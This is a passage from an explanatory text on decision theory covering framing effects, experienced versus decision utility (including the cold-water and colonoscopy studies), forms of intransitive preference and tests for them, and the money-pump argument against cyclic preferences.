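This method works only if Ann's feelings after the toss don't depend on the frame she used. They may well depend on it, because thinking in terms of total wealth is likely to make an occasional loss hurt less. Suppose that if Ann adopts the wealth frame, losing a dollar will hurt her only as much as gaining one pleases her. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 to her in feelings, as the wealth frame implied. If she keeps thinking in gains and losses, it is worth −2.5, as that frame implied. Ann would predict her feelings correctly with whichever frame she used, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. She could pick the frame that will make her happier, but she would then be choosing her feelings rather than predicting them. Tversky and Kahneman call adopting a frame in such a case "an ethically significant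 act", and note that a frame can also express whether someone accepts responsibility for what happens.

Insurance is probably a case where the description of a choice changes how its outcome feels. Psychologists found that 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, yet only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against the same risk. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that paying for protection probably feels different from losing the money. They also discuss a man who develops tennis elbow just after paying his club's membership fee and goes on playing in pain. Playing lets him think of the fee as the price of his tennis. If he stopped, he would have to think of it as wasted, which might feel worse than the pain. The lung cancer statistics are different because a patient's experience of treatment is unlikely to depend on whether her doctor quoted survival rates or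 death rates, so the predictive criterion can be applied.

Reflection may help even when the framing of a choice affects how its outcome feels. Someone who has driven across town to save $5 on a $15 calculator may enjoy the saving less once she realises that she wouldn't have made the trip to save $10 on a $200 purchase. Kahneman and Tversky therefore recommend looking at a decision in several frames before settling how much weight to give such satisfactions. The advice is sensible, but it relies on a concern for consistency to determine which feelings to trust.

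### Four combinations

Preferences can be coherent but predict enjoyment badly, or incoherent but predict it well. Suppose Ann would enjoy the mountains most, a week at home second and the seaside least. The table lists four sets of preferences she might have, and how many of the three pairwise comparisons in each match what she would enjoy more.

| Type | Ann's preferences | Comparisons that match |
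|---|---|---|
| Coherent and predictive | Mountains over home, home over seaside, mountains over seaside | 3 of 3 |
| Coherent but unpredictive | Seaside over home, home over mountains, seaside over mountains | 0 of 3 |
| Incoherent but partly predictive | Mountains over home, home over seaside, seaside over mountains | 2 of 3 |
| Neither | Home over mountains, mountains over seaside, seaside over home | 1 of 3 |

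With the second set of preferences, Ann satisfies every axiom that applies to these choices but is wrong about every pair. With the third, her preferences form a cycle, but she is right about two of the three pairs. The lack of guidance about which preference to reverse matters here. If she removes the cycle by reversing her preference for the seaside over the mountains, all three preferences match her feelings. If she reverses either of the others instead, she becomes coherent but only one preference matches, down from two.

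If Ann's preferences perfectly predict how much she will enjoy each holiday, they must be transitive, because amounts of enjoyment are ordered and her preferences would match that order. The criterion is harder to apply to gambles. It concerns how Ann values particular outcomes, and predicting her enjoyment of each holiday does not determine how she should weigh a 60% chance of one against a 40% chance of another.

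### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman and Tversky described the gap between wanting and enjoying by distinguishing two senses of "value". One is how much an expected outcome adds to an option's appeal, and the other is how much pleasure or pain the outcome actually brings. Kahneman developed the idea in 1994 under the names decision utility and experienced utility, and Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin formalized it in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). The title refers to Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain.

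Their simplest example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. His indifference is coherent because it violates no consistency requirement, but it does not predict his experience.

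Economists ignored experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure it and nobody needed to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first point by comparing pleasure with loudness and warmth. These are also private sensations, yet psychologists measure them, and the relation between the stimulus and the reported intensity is similar across people. In one study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy. A score calculated from these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. This is good evidence that other people can observe discomfort, at least when it is physical and strong.

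An experience lasts for some time, so judging a choice by experience also requires a way to add up its moments. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or pain of a single moment instant utility, with 0 for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They propose three axioms for the total utility of an episode. Adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged. Making any moment better never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They prove that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

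∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 the value 0. In other words, the total is the area under a curve of momentary feeling, after a suitable rescaling of the feelings.

The first two axioms alone imply that extra pain at the end of an episode never makes the episode better. Adding a neutral minute to the end of a painful episode leaves the total unchanged. Making that minute painful is the reverse of an improvement, so it cannot raise the total.

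### The cold-water experiment

In 1993 Kahneman and three colleagues published an experiment in which most people chose extra pain. Each participant held one hand in painfully cold water and then, seven minutes later, the other. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the first 60 seconds were the same, but the hand then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. Half of the participants did the long trial first. Seven minutes after the second trial, the experimenters told participants they would repeat one of the two exactly and asked them to choose which.

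The 32 participants in the main experiment also recorded their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the pain fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Seventeen of these 21 chose to repeat the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. Altogether, 22 of the 32, or 69%, chose the trial with more pain. Among 37 new participants who did not have to record their pain, 65% did the same.

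Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people looking back on an episode seem to judge it by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moments, and to ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain peaked at 8.5 after 60 seconds, when the short trial ended. The short trial then has a remembered score of (8.5 + 8.5) ÷ 2 = 8.5, and the long trial, which ended at 4.4, has one of (8.5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 6.45. The long trial seems milder in memory even though it contains all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more.

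Interviews after the experiment count against some other explanations. Participants did not want to prove that they could endure more, and they never described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. They felt more relief on taking the hand out after the short trial, so relief does not explain the preference for the long one. Most could also say which trial had lasted longer. The samples were small, but the explanation correctly identifies who chose the long trial, and the same preference appeared with noise. People who heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound, and then the same sound followed by four quieter seconds, tended to prefer hearing the longer version again.

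The pattern in memory also appears outside the laboratory. Patients at a Toronto hospital had colonoscopies that varied widely in length and averaged 23 minutes. Their later ratings of how bad the procedure was had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final pain. In a larger study of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

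Participants in the cold-water experiment knew what they wanted, since people almost always chose the shorter episode when researchers described such episodes side by side. Similarly, everybody chose the better total in the paired gambles once it was visible. But researchers could find the mistake in the gambles just by adding up the numbers on the page, whereas in the cold-water experiment they had to record the pain as it happened and compare it with the choice.

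### Forecasting one's own feelings

Advising people to ask "What will I feel then?" assumes that they can answer, and the cold-water experiment gives one reason to doubt it. People base their expectations on memory, so anyone who has forgotten how long an experience lasted is likely to misjudge the next one. Participants who asked themselves how each trial would feel might well have chosen the long one anyway.

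In a 1992 study by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, participants predicted how their liking for a food, such as plain yogurt, would change if they ate it every day for about a week. They then ate the food on that schedule. Their predictions had little or no correlation with how their tastes changed.

Kahneman and Tversky describe two things that make feelings hard to forecast. People judge what they get against a reference point that shifts with their expectations and with what others have, so an employee may experience a raise as a loss if everyone else in the office gets a larger one. People also get used to their circumstances. The psychologists Brickman and Campbell even suggested that people adapt so quickly that any improvement makes them happier only briefly. If so, someone who chooses a house by imagining her first week in it will overestimate how happy it will make her over the years she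 lives there.

These errors limit the predictive criterion as advice, but not as a standard. Weather forecasts are often wrong too, but they should still match the weather. A person can improve her forecasts by keeping a record during an experience or by asking people who are going through it now. But if she has no idea which forecast is better, she cannot use the criterion to settle an inconsistency, and she is in much the same position as someone who relies on coherence alone.

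### Objections to the predictive criterion

People often have good reasons to want things other than experiences. A woman may buy life insurance so that her children will have enough money after she dies. She will feel nothing when they receive it, so her preference doesn't predict any satisfaction of her own, but it would be strange to call it irrational. The objection applies even to the disease problem. Choosing a programme by how it will make the official feel seems mistaken, because what matters is what happens to the 600 people.

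Kahneman and colleagues largely accept this. They do not endorse Bentham's view that only pleasure and pain should guide action. They apply their analysis where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant way to assess the outcome, and they claim only that some such cases exist. One plausible case is a choice between two medical procedures with the same benefits. Limiting the criterion to such cases keeps it defensible, but it also brings back the problem that the theorists of coherence wanted to avoid, because someone has to decide when experience is what counts and defend that decision.

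Another difficulty is that remembered feelings can differ from momentary ones, as they did in the cold water, and it is unclear which a preference should predict. Kahneman and colleagues favour the sum of the moments, regardless of their order. On this view, a holiday that starts badly and ends well is exactly as good as one with the same moments in reverse. Many people would disagree, and could say that how an experience unfolds matters as well as what it contains. One answer is that a happy ending is better because people enjoy looking back on it, and that enjoyment belongs in the sum too. Kahneman and colleagues include this later enjoyment by counting a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and stories that follow it.

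Once memories count, however, it is less certain that the participants who chose the long trial made a mistake. A milder memory might be worth 30 seconds of discomfort if it spared them enough distress later. But a minute in cold water seems unlikely to trouble anyone for long, so they probably did make a mistake. The answer is less clear for the colonoscopy patients. The researchers added the painful minute to test whether a better memory could make patients more willing to have another examination, and an examination that finds a disease early may be worth far more than avoiding a minute's discomfort.

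A defender of coherence can also object that the predictive criterion depends on the standard it is supposed to supplement. If Ann prefers the sure programme under one description and the gamble under another, she has no single preference to compare with her later feelings. This objection is too strong, because we can check each of her preferences separately, as the table of holidays shows. It is more convincing when applied to how much she wants something. A claim that she wants the seaside twice as much as she will enjoy it requires a utility scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard method of constructing one from her choices works only if her preferences satisfy their axioms.

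Measuring experience also requires consistency. The three axioms for total utility specify how judgments of different episodes must fit together, and without such rules there would be no total for a preference to predict. The axioms assume that episodes can be ranked from worse to better without cycles.

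## Transitivity and cyclic preferences

Someone who ranks holidays only by how much she will enjoy them has transitive preferences. But people also choose by rules of thumb, by comparing one feature at a time, or by imagining how they will later feel about the options they rejected, and none of these methods guarantees transitivity. Philosophers disagree about whether having intransitive preferences is a mistake, and psychologists about how many people have them.

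### Three ways to be intransitive

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of cyclic preferences involving three cups of coffee, with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) and three lumps (C). The drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, but she can taste the difference between A and C. She wants to cut down on sugar, so she prefers the cup with less sugar when two cups taste the same to her, but she prefers the sweeter cup when she can taste a difference. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

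Her preferences violate acyclicity, which forbids strict preferences that form a circle of any length. Transitivity of strict preference is a stronger condition, requiring that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z. Suppose that her sweet tooth and her wish to cut down balance exactly when she compares one lump with three. Her preferences no longer form a circle, but they still violate transitivity because she prefers A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Transitivity of indifference similarly requires that if X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ∼ Z. A drinker who cares only about taste violates this condition if she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers three lumps to one.

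| What the drinker cares about | One or two lumps | Two or three lumps | One or three lumps | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sugar if the taste is the same, otherwise sweetness | A ≻ B | B ≻ C | C ≻ A | Acyclicity and transitivity of strict preference |
| The same, but the two concerns balance for A and C | A ≻ B | B ≻ C | A ∼ C | Transitivity of strict preference |
| Taste only | A ∼ B | B ∼ C | C ≻ A | Transitivity of indifference |

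The transitivity axiom, which applies to weak preference, rules out all three patterns, so none of these drinkers has a utility function. The last drinker comes close to having one, because she prefers one cup to another exactly when its number of lumps is higher by more than 1. The psychologist Duncan Luce described this kind of structure in 1956 and called it a semiorder. An ordinary ranking underlies her choices, and her weak preferences are intransitive only because she can't taste small differences.

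### Arguments that do not involve losing money

Gustafsson's own case against cycles is that they allow someone to exploit the agent. Two other arguments would apply even if nobody ever tried.

One argument that rational preferences are transitive comes from the meaning of "better". In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome argues that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Carla, then Ann is taller than Carla, and anyone who denies this has misunderstood "taller". "Better" is the comparative of "good", so it is transitive too. If a rational agent prefers one thing to another exactly when she judges it better, her preferences must also be transitive.

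The argument would establish all three forms of transitivity at once, but both of its steps are open to question. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without thinking tea better in any sense, so the link between preference and judgments of betterness needs a defence. And some relations that sound like comparatives are cyclic. For example, three dice might each have three equally likely numbers: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Broome can answer that "more likely to beat" relates two dice to each other, whereas "taller" compares amounts of something that each person has independently of the other. But then the argument assumes that each option has its own amount of goodness regardless of the alternatives, which critics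 of transitivity deny.

The other argument is that a cycle can leave an agent with no permissible choice. Under what Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, an agent may choose an option only if she prefers no available alternative to it. When the first coffee drinker is offered all three cups, she prefers some other cup to each of them, so the rule forbids every choice. She could instead adopt the more lenient Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only if she prefers some alternative both to it and to everything she prefers it to. This rule allows her any of the three cups, but would still exclude a cup of A that cost extra. She can then make a choice, but she will prefer another available cup to whichever one she takes.

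The objection that no option is best applies only to cyclic preferences. With the second set of preferences in the table, the drinker can take one lump, since she prefers nothing to it. With the third, she can take either two lumps or three. As long as an agent's preferences are acyclic, any finite set of options contains at least one that she would not immediately want to exchange for another.

### Several criteria

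Preferences can form a cycle when a person judges options by several standards. Suppose a job seeker ranks three jobs, from best to worst, as A, B, C on pay; B, C, A on interest; and C, A, B on location, and prefers whichever of two jobs wins on more of the three standards. A beats B on pay and location, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and location. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found the same structure in voting. Even if each of three voters has a transitive ranking, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

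The obvious objection to her rule is that it counts wins but ignores their size. If she scored each job on pay, interest and location and added up the scores, her preferences would no longer form a cycle. But she would need a rate for trading interesting work against a shorter commute, and she may not have one.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a choice rule that depends on the size of the difference between options. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. She therefore treats candidates within 3 points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers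 the third to the first because of the third's higher IQ.

The employer has a good reason to give small IQ gaps little weight, but not to ignore them. Two gaps that she ignores can add up to one that she treats as decisive. Giving each IQ point a small weight would allow for the test's unreliability and keep her preferences transitive. Still, her rule is quick, and she will seldom meet three candidates whose scores are spaced in a way that produces a cycle.

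### Regret

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden made a more direct challenge in *Regret Theory* (1982), which they offered as a theory of rational choice. In their theory, a person who chooses an option compares what she gets with what she would have got from the alternative, and feels regret or rejoicing accordingly. She prefers A to B when

p₁Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂Q(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0,

where p₁ is the probability of the first state of the world, a₁ and b₁ are the values of what A and B give her in it, and so on for the other states. The function Q turns a difference in value into a strength of feeling. A loss of a given size counts as much as an equal gain, but large differences count out of proportion to small ones.

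Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

For illustration, let the strength of feeling be the square of the difference in dollars. If she takes A over B, she falls $10 behind on red and on white and comes out $20 ahead on blue, so the sum is

(−100 − 100 + 400) ÷ 3 = 66.7,

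and she prefers A. The same sum favours B over C, and C over A. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent among the three, since each gives an equal chance of $10, $20 and $30.

Loomes and Sugden did not consider this irrational. If people feel regret, it seems reasonable for them to take it into account. Her preferences may satisfy the predictive criterion, because they correctly anticipate how she will feel. Preferences that predict enjoyment must be transitive only if each option brings a fixed amount of enjoyment, but here the pleasure of winning $20 depends on what she would otherwise have won.

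### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) extends the coffee example. Doctors fit a man with a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may stay where he is or go up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He has compared the settings during a trial period, so he knows what the high ones are like.

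At every setting, another $10,000 for no noticeable pain seems worth taking. Yet at 1,000 he would be in such agony that he would gladly return the $10 million to be at 0 again. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn recommended that the man choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. Quinn did not think the man should simply revise his preferences.

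A critic can reply that if avoiding the pain at setting 1,000 is worth more than $10 million to the self-torturer, then each of the thousand steps does him more than $10,000 worth of harm on average, and at least one of them is a bad bargain. Quinn's defender will say that a step the self-torturer cannot feel does him no harm, and that the harms need not add up. But Gustafsson points out that a person may be able to tell two things apart indirectly. If two lumps of sugar taste the same as three but one lump does not, a person can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three. Likewise, settings 500 and 501 might feel the same as each other while only one of them feels worse than 480. This makes it hard to believe that every step is harmless, though it doesn't show which one to refuse. Quinn's advice about stopping may be sound even for someone who accepts transitivity.

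### Chains of trade-offs

Larry Temkin's examples concern what is better, so they bear on the argument from meaning as well as on preferences. *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996) rests on three judgments that many people find compelling. The first is that any pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. The second is that a series of such steps leads from severe torture down to something like an extra mosquito bite each month. The third is that two years of torture are worse than the mosquito bites, however long the life in which the bites occur. The first two judgments imply that each stage in the series is better than the next. If "better than" is transitive, the torture is therefore better than the bites, which contradicts the third judgment.

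Suppose each step cuts the pain's intensity by 10% and triples its duration. Someone who measures pain by intensity multiplied by time will find 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as much pain at every step, and will conclude that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Someone who thinks no number of bites could be as bad as torture must hold that at some step the shorter, more intense pain is worse. Both keep transitivity by giving up one of the judgments. On Temkin's account, all the judgments seem true because different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a lot when we compare two similar pains, but hardly at all when we compare torture with an itch.

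Broome answers that people have no reason to trust their intuitions about very large numbers, and the last comparison involves an unimaginably long life. This is a fair objection to the third judgment, but it also weakens the first, because the steps near the bottom of the series involve such lives too. It therefore does not settle which judgment is false.

### What counts as the same option

One way to save transitivity is to count regret as part of the outcome. Winning $10 and missing out on $30 is a different experience from winning $10 and missing out on $20. If a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, these are different outcomes, and each gamble in the regret example changes with the gamble it is compared to.

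The standard example is Broome's, which Gustafsson also uses. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is the same option in both comparisons. But staying at home would be cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we count staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering as two options, he has a transitive ranking. From best to worst, it is: home having turned down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home having turned down mountaineering.

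If anyone may split any option, however, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Three choices between A and B, B and C, and C and A involve six options if we label each option with its rival, as in "A, having turned down B". Each of the six appears in only one choice, so the choices cannot form a cycle. The first coffee drinker could defend her choices in the same way.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's version treats outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two rules will rarely give different results. Both let us distinguish outcomes by whether they involve cowardice, which a reasonable person may care about, but not merely by whether another option was available.

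Gustafsson also needs his rule to solve another problem. Suppose the man also prefers mountaineering to "home, having turned down Rome". His preferences would then form a genuine cycle, but no one could offer him a choice between these two options, because once mountaineering is available, Rome is no longer the only alternative he turned down. Gustafsson answers that the man may reasonably care about whether he is a coward. Rationality requires him to be indifferent between "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, without being a coward", so they count as one option. He could face a choice between that option and mountaineering if, for example, he had already climbed the mountain and had nothing to prove.

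The coffee cups seem to pose a problem for this rule. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump counts as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three. So one lump must be the same outcome as three, although the drinker can taste the difference. Gustafsson again appeals to indirect comparison, arguing that because the drinker can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three, rationality does not require her to treat them alike.

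Both limits require decision theorists to judge which differences a person may reasonably care about, although the theory was meant to examine only whether preferences fit together. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may rationally prefer departs from a purely formal decision theory. The economist Amartya Sen had drawn a more sceptical lesson in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one of his examples, a guest takes nothing when a single apple is left in the basket, but takes that same apple when there is another beside it. Her choices look inconsistent until one learns that she thinks it rude to take the last one.

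Sen concluded that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict one another by themselves. They conflict only in light of something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or manners. Broome and Gustafsson could restore consistency by redescribing her options as "taking the last apple" and "taking one of several", but only because they know about her manners. They and Sen agree that an observer needs this knowledge, so on either view her choices alone cannot show that her preferences are cyclic. Broome and Gustafsson use the knowledge to describe the options and then apply the rule, whereas Sen doubts that a rule about choices alone was ever a requirement of reason.

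### Tversky's gambles

Gambles for small sums of money reduce this difficulty because, apart from regret, people have little reason to value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. Tversky used five such gambles to test whether he could produce reliable cycles, not to estimate how common cycles are.

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
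| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average winnings | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to use the same rule as the employer. They would overlook the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but notice the difference between a and e and take the better chance.

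Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions they made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would forget their earlier answers, and at the end of a session they played one gamble they had chosen. Because people do not always answer the same way, he counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time. By that measure six of the eight had intransitive preferences, five of them to a statistically significant degree, and always in the direction he had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

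Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make him intransitive, the student said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. All the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. The effect also depended on how far apart the probabilities and prizes were. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between prizes.

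### Cycles or changes of mind?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that a person's majority choices over repeated occasions can form a cycle even when her preferences are transitive on each occasion. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and teaches in a different building each day. She picks whichever meeting place is closer to where she has been teaching, so she has a transitive ranking each day. Over the week, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, which is Condorcet's circle within one person.

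They proposed a test that allows for changes of mind. If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, she must prefer A to C whenever she prefers both A to B and B to C. The chances of choosing each option then have to obey

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% would fail, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though his majority choices are transitive.

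Tversky's student who chose a over e 15% of the time chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. With 20 choices for each pair, he fell three choices short. He also broke five other inequalities of this kind, but chance could easily explain all six violations together (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a clearly significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They also repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois undergraduates, whom they did not select in advance, and added a second set of money gambles and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one of the 18 broke the inequalities significantly, and did so in both sets of money gambles. The 2016 paper *Risky decision making* adds that other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern had also failed.

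The test rarely classifies transitive preferences as cyclic, but it can miss real cycles. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and have the reverse cycle the rest of the time. She never has a transitive ranking, but her choices have exactly the same frequencies as the professor's, so she passes too. Regenwetter and colleagues allowed that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but thought the simpler account should be preferred. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the method's assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking at random for every choice. He contrasted it with an approach in which people keep the same preferences for a while but sometimes make mistakes when they answer.

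### More recent tests

In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, covering 116 people. They fitted two models that permit cycles. One is a version of the employer's threshold rule. In the other, a person weighs the difference in probability against the difference in prize, and a large difference can count for more than the smaller differences that make it up combined, much as in regret theory. For 41 people (35%), the evidence strongly favoured a form of one of these models, usually the second, that predicts majority cycles. Because 26 of the 116 had taken only a preliminary test, the share among those with full data is closer to 46%.

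By the stricter standard of Regenwetter's inequalities, the number falls to 27, including one of the 18 unselected Illinois students. Researchers had chosen the people in some of the other samples because they showed signs of intransitivity, and all five studies used gambles designed to provoke it. The reanalysis makes it likely that some people have real cycles over such gambles, but it cannot be used to estimate how common cycles are across people or choices in general.

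Response times may help to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise, because people tend to choose more slowly when their preference is weak. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, analysed response times and choice frequencies in two datasets. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations were genuine and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain them. Their method has the advantage over earlier tests of not requiring a particular formula for the noise, though the study is still a working paper.

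The cycles that regret theory predicts have a similarly mixed record. Many experiments found them, but Humphrey argued that event-splitting best explains why they appear and disappear with small changes in presentation. People give an outcome more weight when the experimenter lists it under two events than under one, as they did with the two winning colours in Tversky and Kahneman's marble problem. On that account, the cycles come from violations of invariance. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each participant's attitudes and built choices that should have produced cycles in that person, but observed only a few. A transitive form of prospect theory predicted the choices better. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, had more success finding cycles with lotteries arranged like the three dice, so that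 each tends to beat the next. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern.

Cyclic preferences seem to be rare when nobody sets out to provoke them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people made pairwise choices between ways of dividing a budget under three headings. The choices of 69 people were transitive in every group of comparisons. One of the other seven preferred a 25–50–25 split to 42–32–26, and 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, but 25–32–43 to 25–50–25. People's rankings were not very stable, however. Only 26 people kept the same order of alternatives across three versions of the task that altered the budgets to different degrees.

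Experimenters have also asked people directly whether they want to be transitive. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck let participants choose both lotteries and rules for their decisions. Most wanted to follow the standard axioms, and those whose lottery choices broke a rule often changed the choices to fit it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) finds good reason to worry that this design favoured the axioms. The experiment offered a chance to revise only to people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it, not to those who had rejected the rule from the start. It also did not mention reasons for rejecting a rule, such as the wish to avoid regret.

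## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is so much better, so she pays the dean $20 to change the contract. The dean then mentions an associate professorship at $5,500. It has more prestige for only a little less money, so she pays another $20 to get it. But the full professorship has still more prestige, again for only a little less money, so she pays a third $20 and gets back the contract she started with. She is now $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

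*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with this story, which retells an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. In their version, quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), a department head charges $25 each time. The candidate prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. She ignores small gaps in salary but lets a large one decide, as Tversky's employer does with intelligence.

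A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free. The money-pump argument is that preferences are irrational if they would make an otherwise rational agent do this. Unlike Broome's argument from the meaning of "better", it does not require each option to have its own amount of goodness. Its only standard for judging the agent is her own preferences.

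### What the story takes for granted

The money pump works only if the candidate prefers each new contract enough to pay $20 for it and her preferences stay the same throughout. She must also care only about which contract and how much money she ends up with. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that someone who pays to travel from city to city until she is home again may have wanted the journey.

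Two other assumptions weaken the argument more. The candidate treats each trade as if it were the only one she would ever make, and the dean knows what he will offer next while she does not. Losing money to someone who knows more does not show that a person is irrational. Someone who buys a house without knowing about the motorway planned behind it has been unlucky, but her preferences may be perfectly coherent. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent who knows every offer from the start.

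However, the argument requires only one payment, not three. Let A⁻ be the full professorship minus a small fee. A⁻ is a souring of A, meaning a version that is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. In the standard money pump, the agent starts with A and may trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻. If she accepts all three trades, she has paid a fee for the contract she already had.

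### How foresight stops the standard pump

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the trades are leading will refuse to keep trading. Backward induction makes this objection precise. An agent who uses it works out what she would choose at the last step, then makes each earlier choice based on what she predicts she would do later.

Suppose the agent holds B and faces the last trade. She prefers A to B, and the fee is too small to change that, so she would take A⁻. One step earlier she holds C. If she trades it for B, she will end up with A⁻, and if she refuses, she keeps C. She prefers C to A, and therefore to A⁻, so she would refuse. At the start, then, trading A for C means ending up with C, which she prefers. She accepts the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing. If the dean charges $20 for every trade, she pays him once and gets a contract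 that she did not have before.

Foresight protects the agent from the money pump here because a refusal ends the offers. She can keep A by refusing the first trade, so she accepts it only if she correctly expects to end up with something she prefers to A.

An agent who makes a plan also needs to ask whether she will stick to it. She might decide that B is a reasonable outcome and accept two trades to get it. Once she holds B, however, she will prefer A⁻ and pay to trade again.

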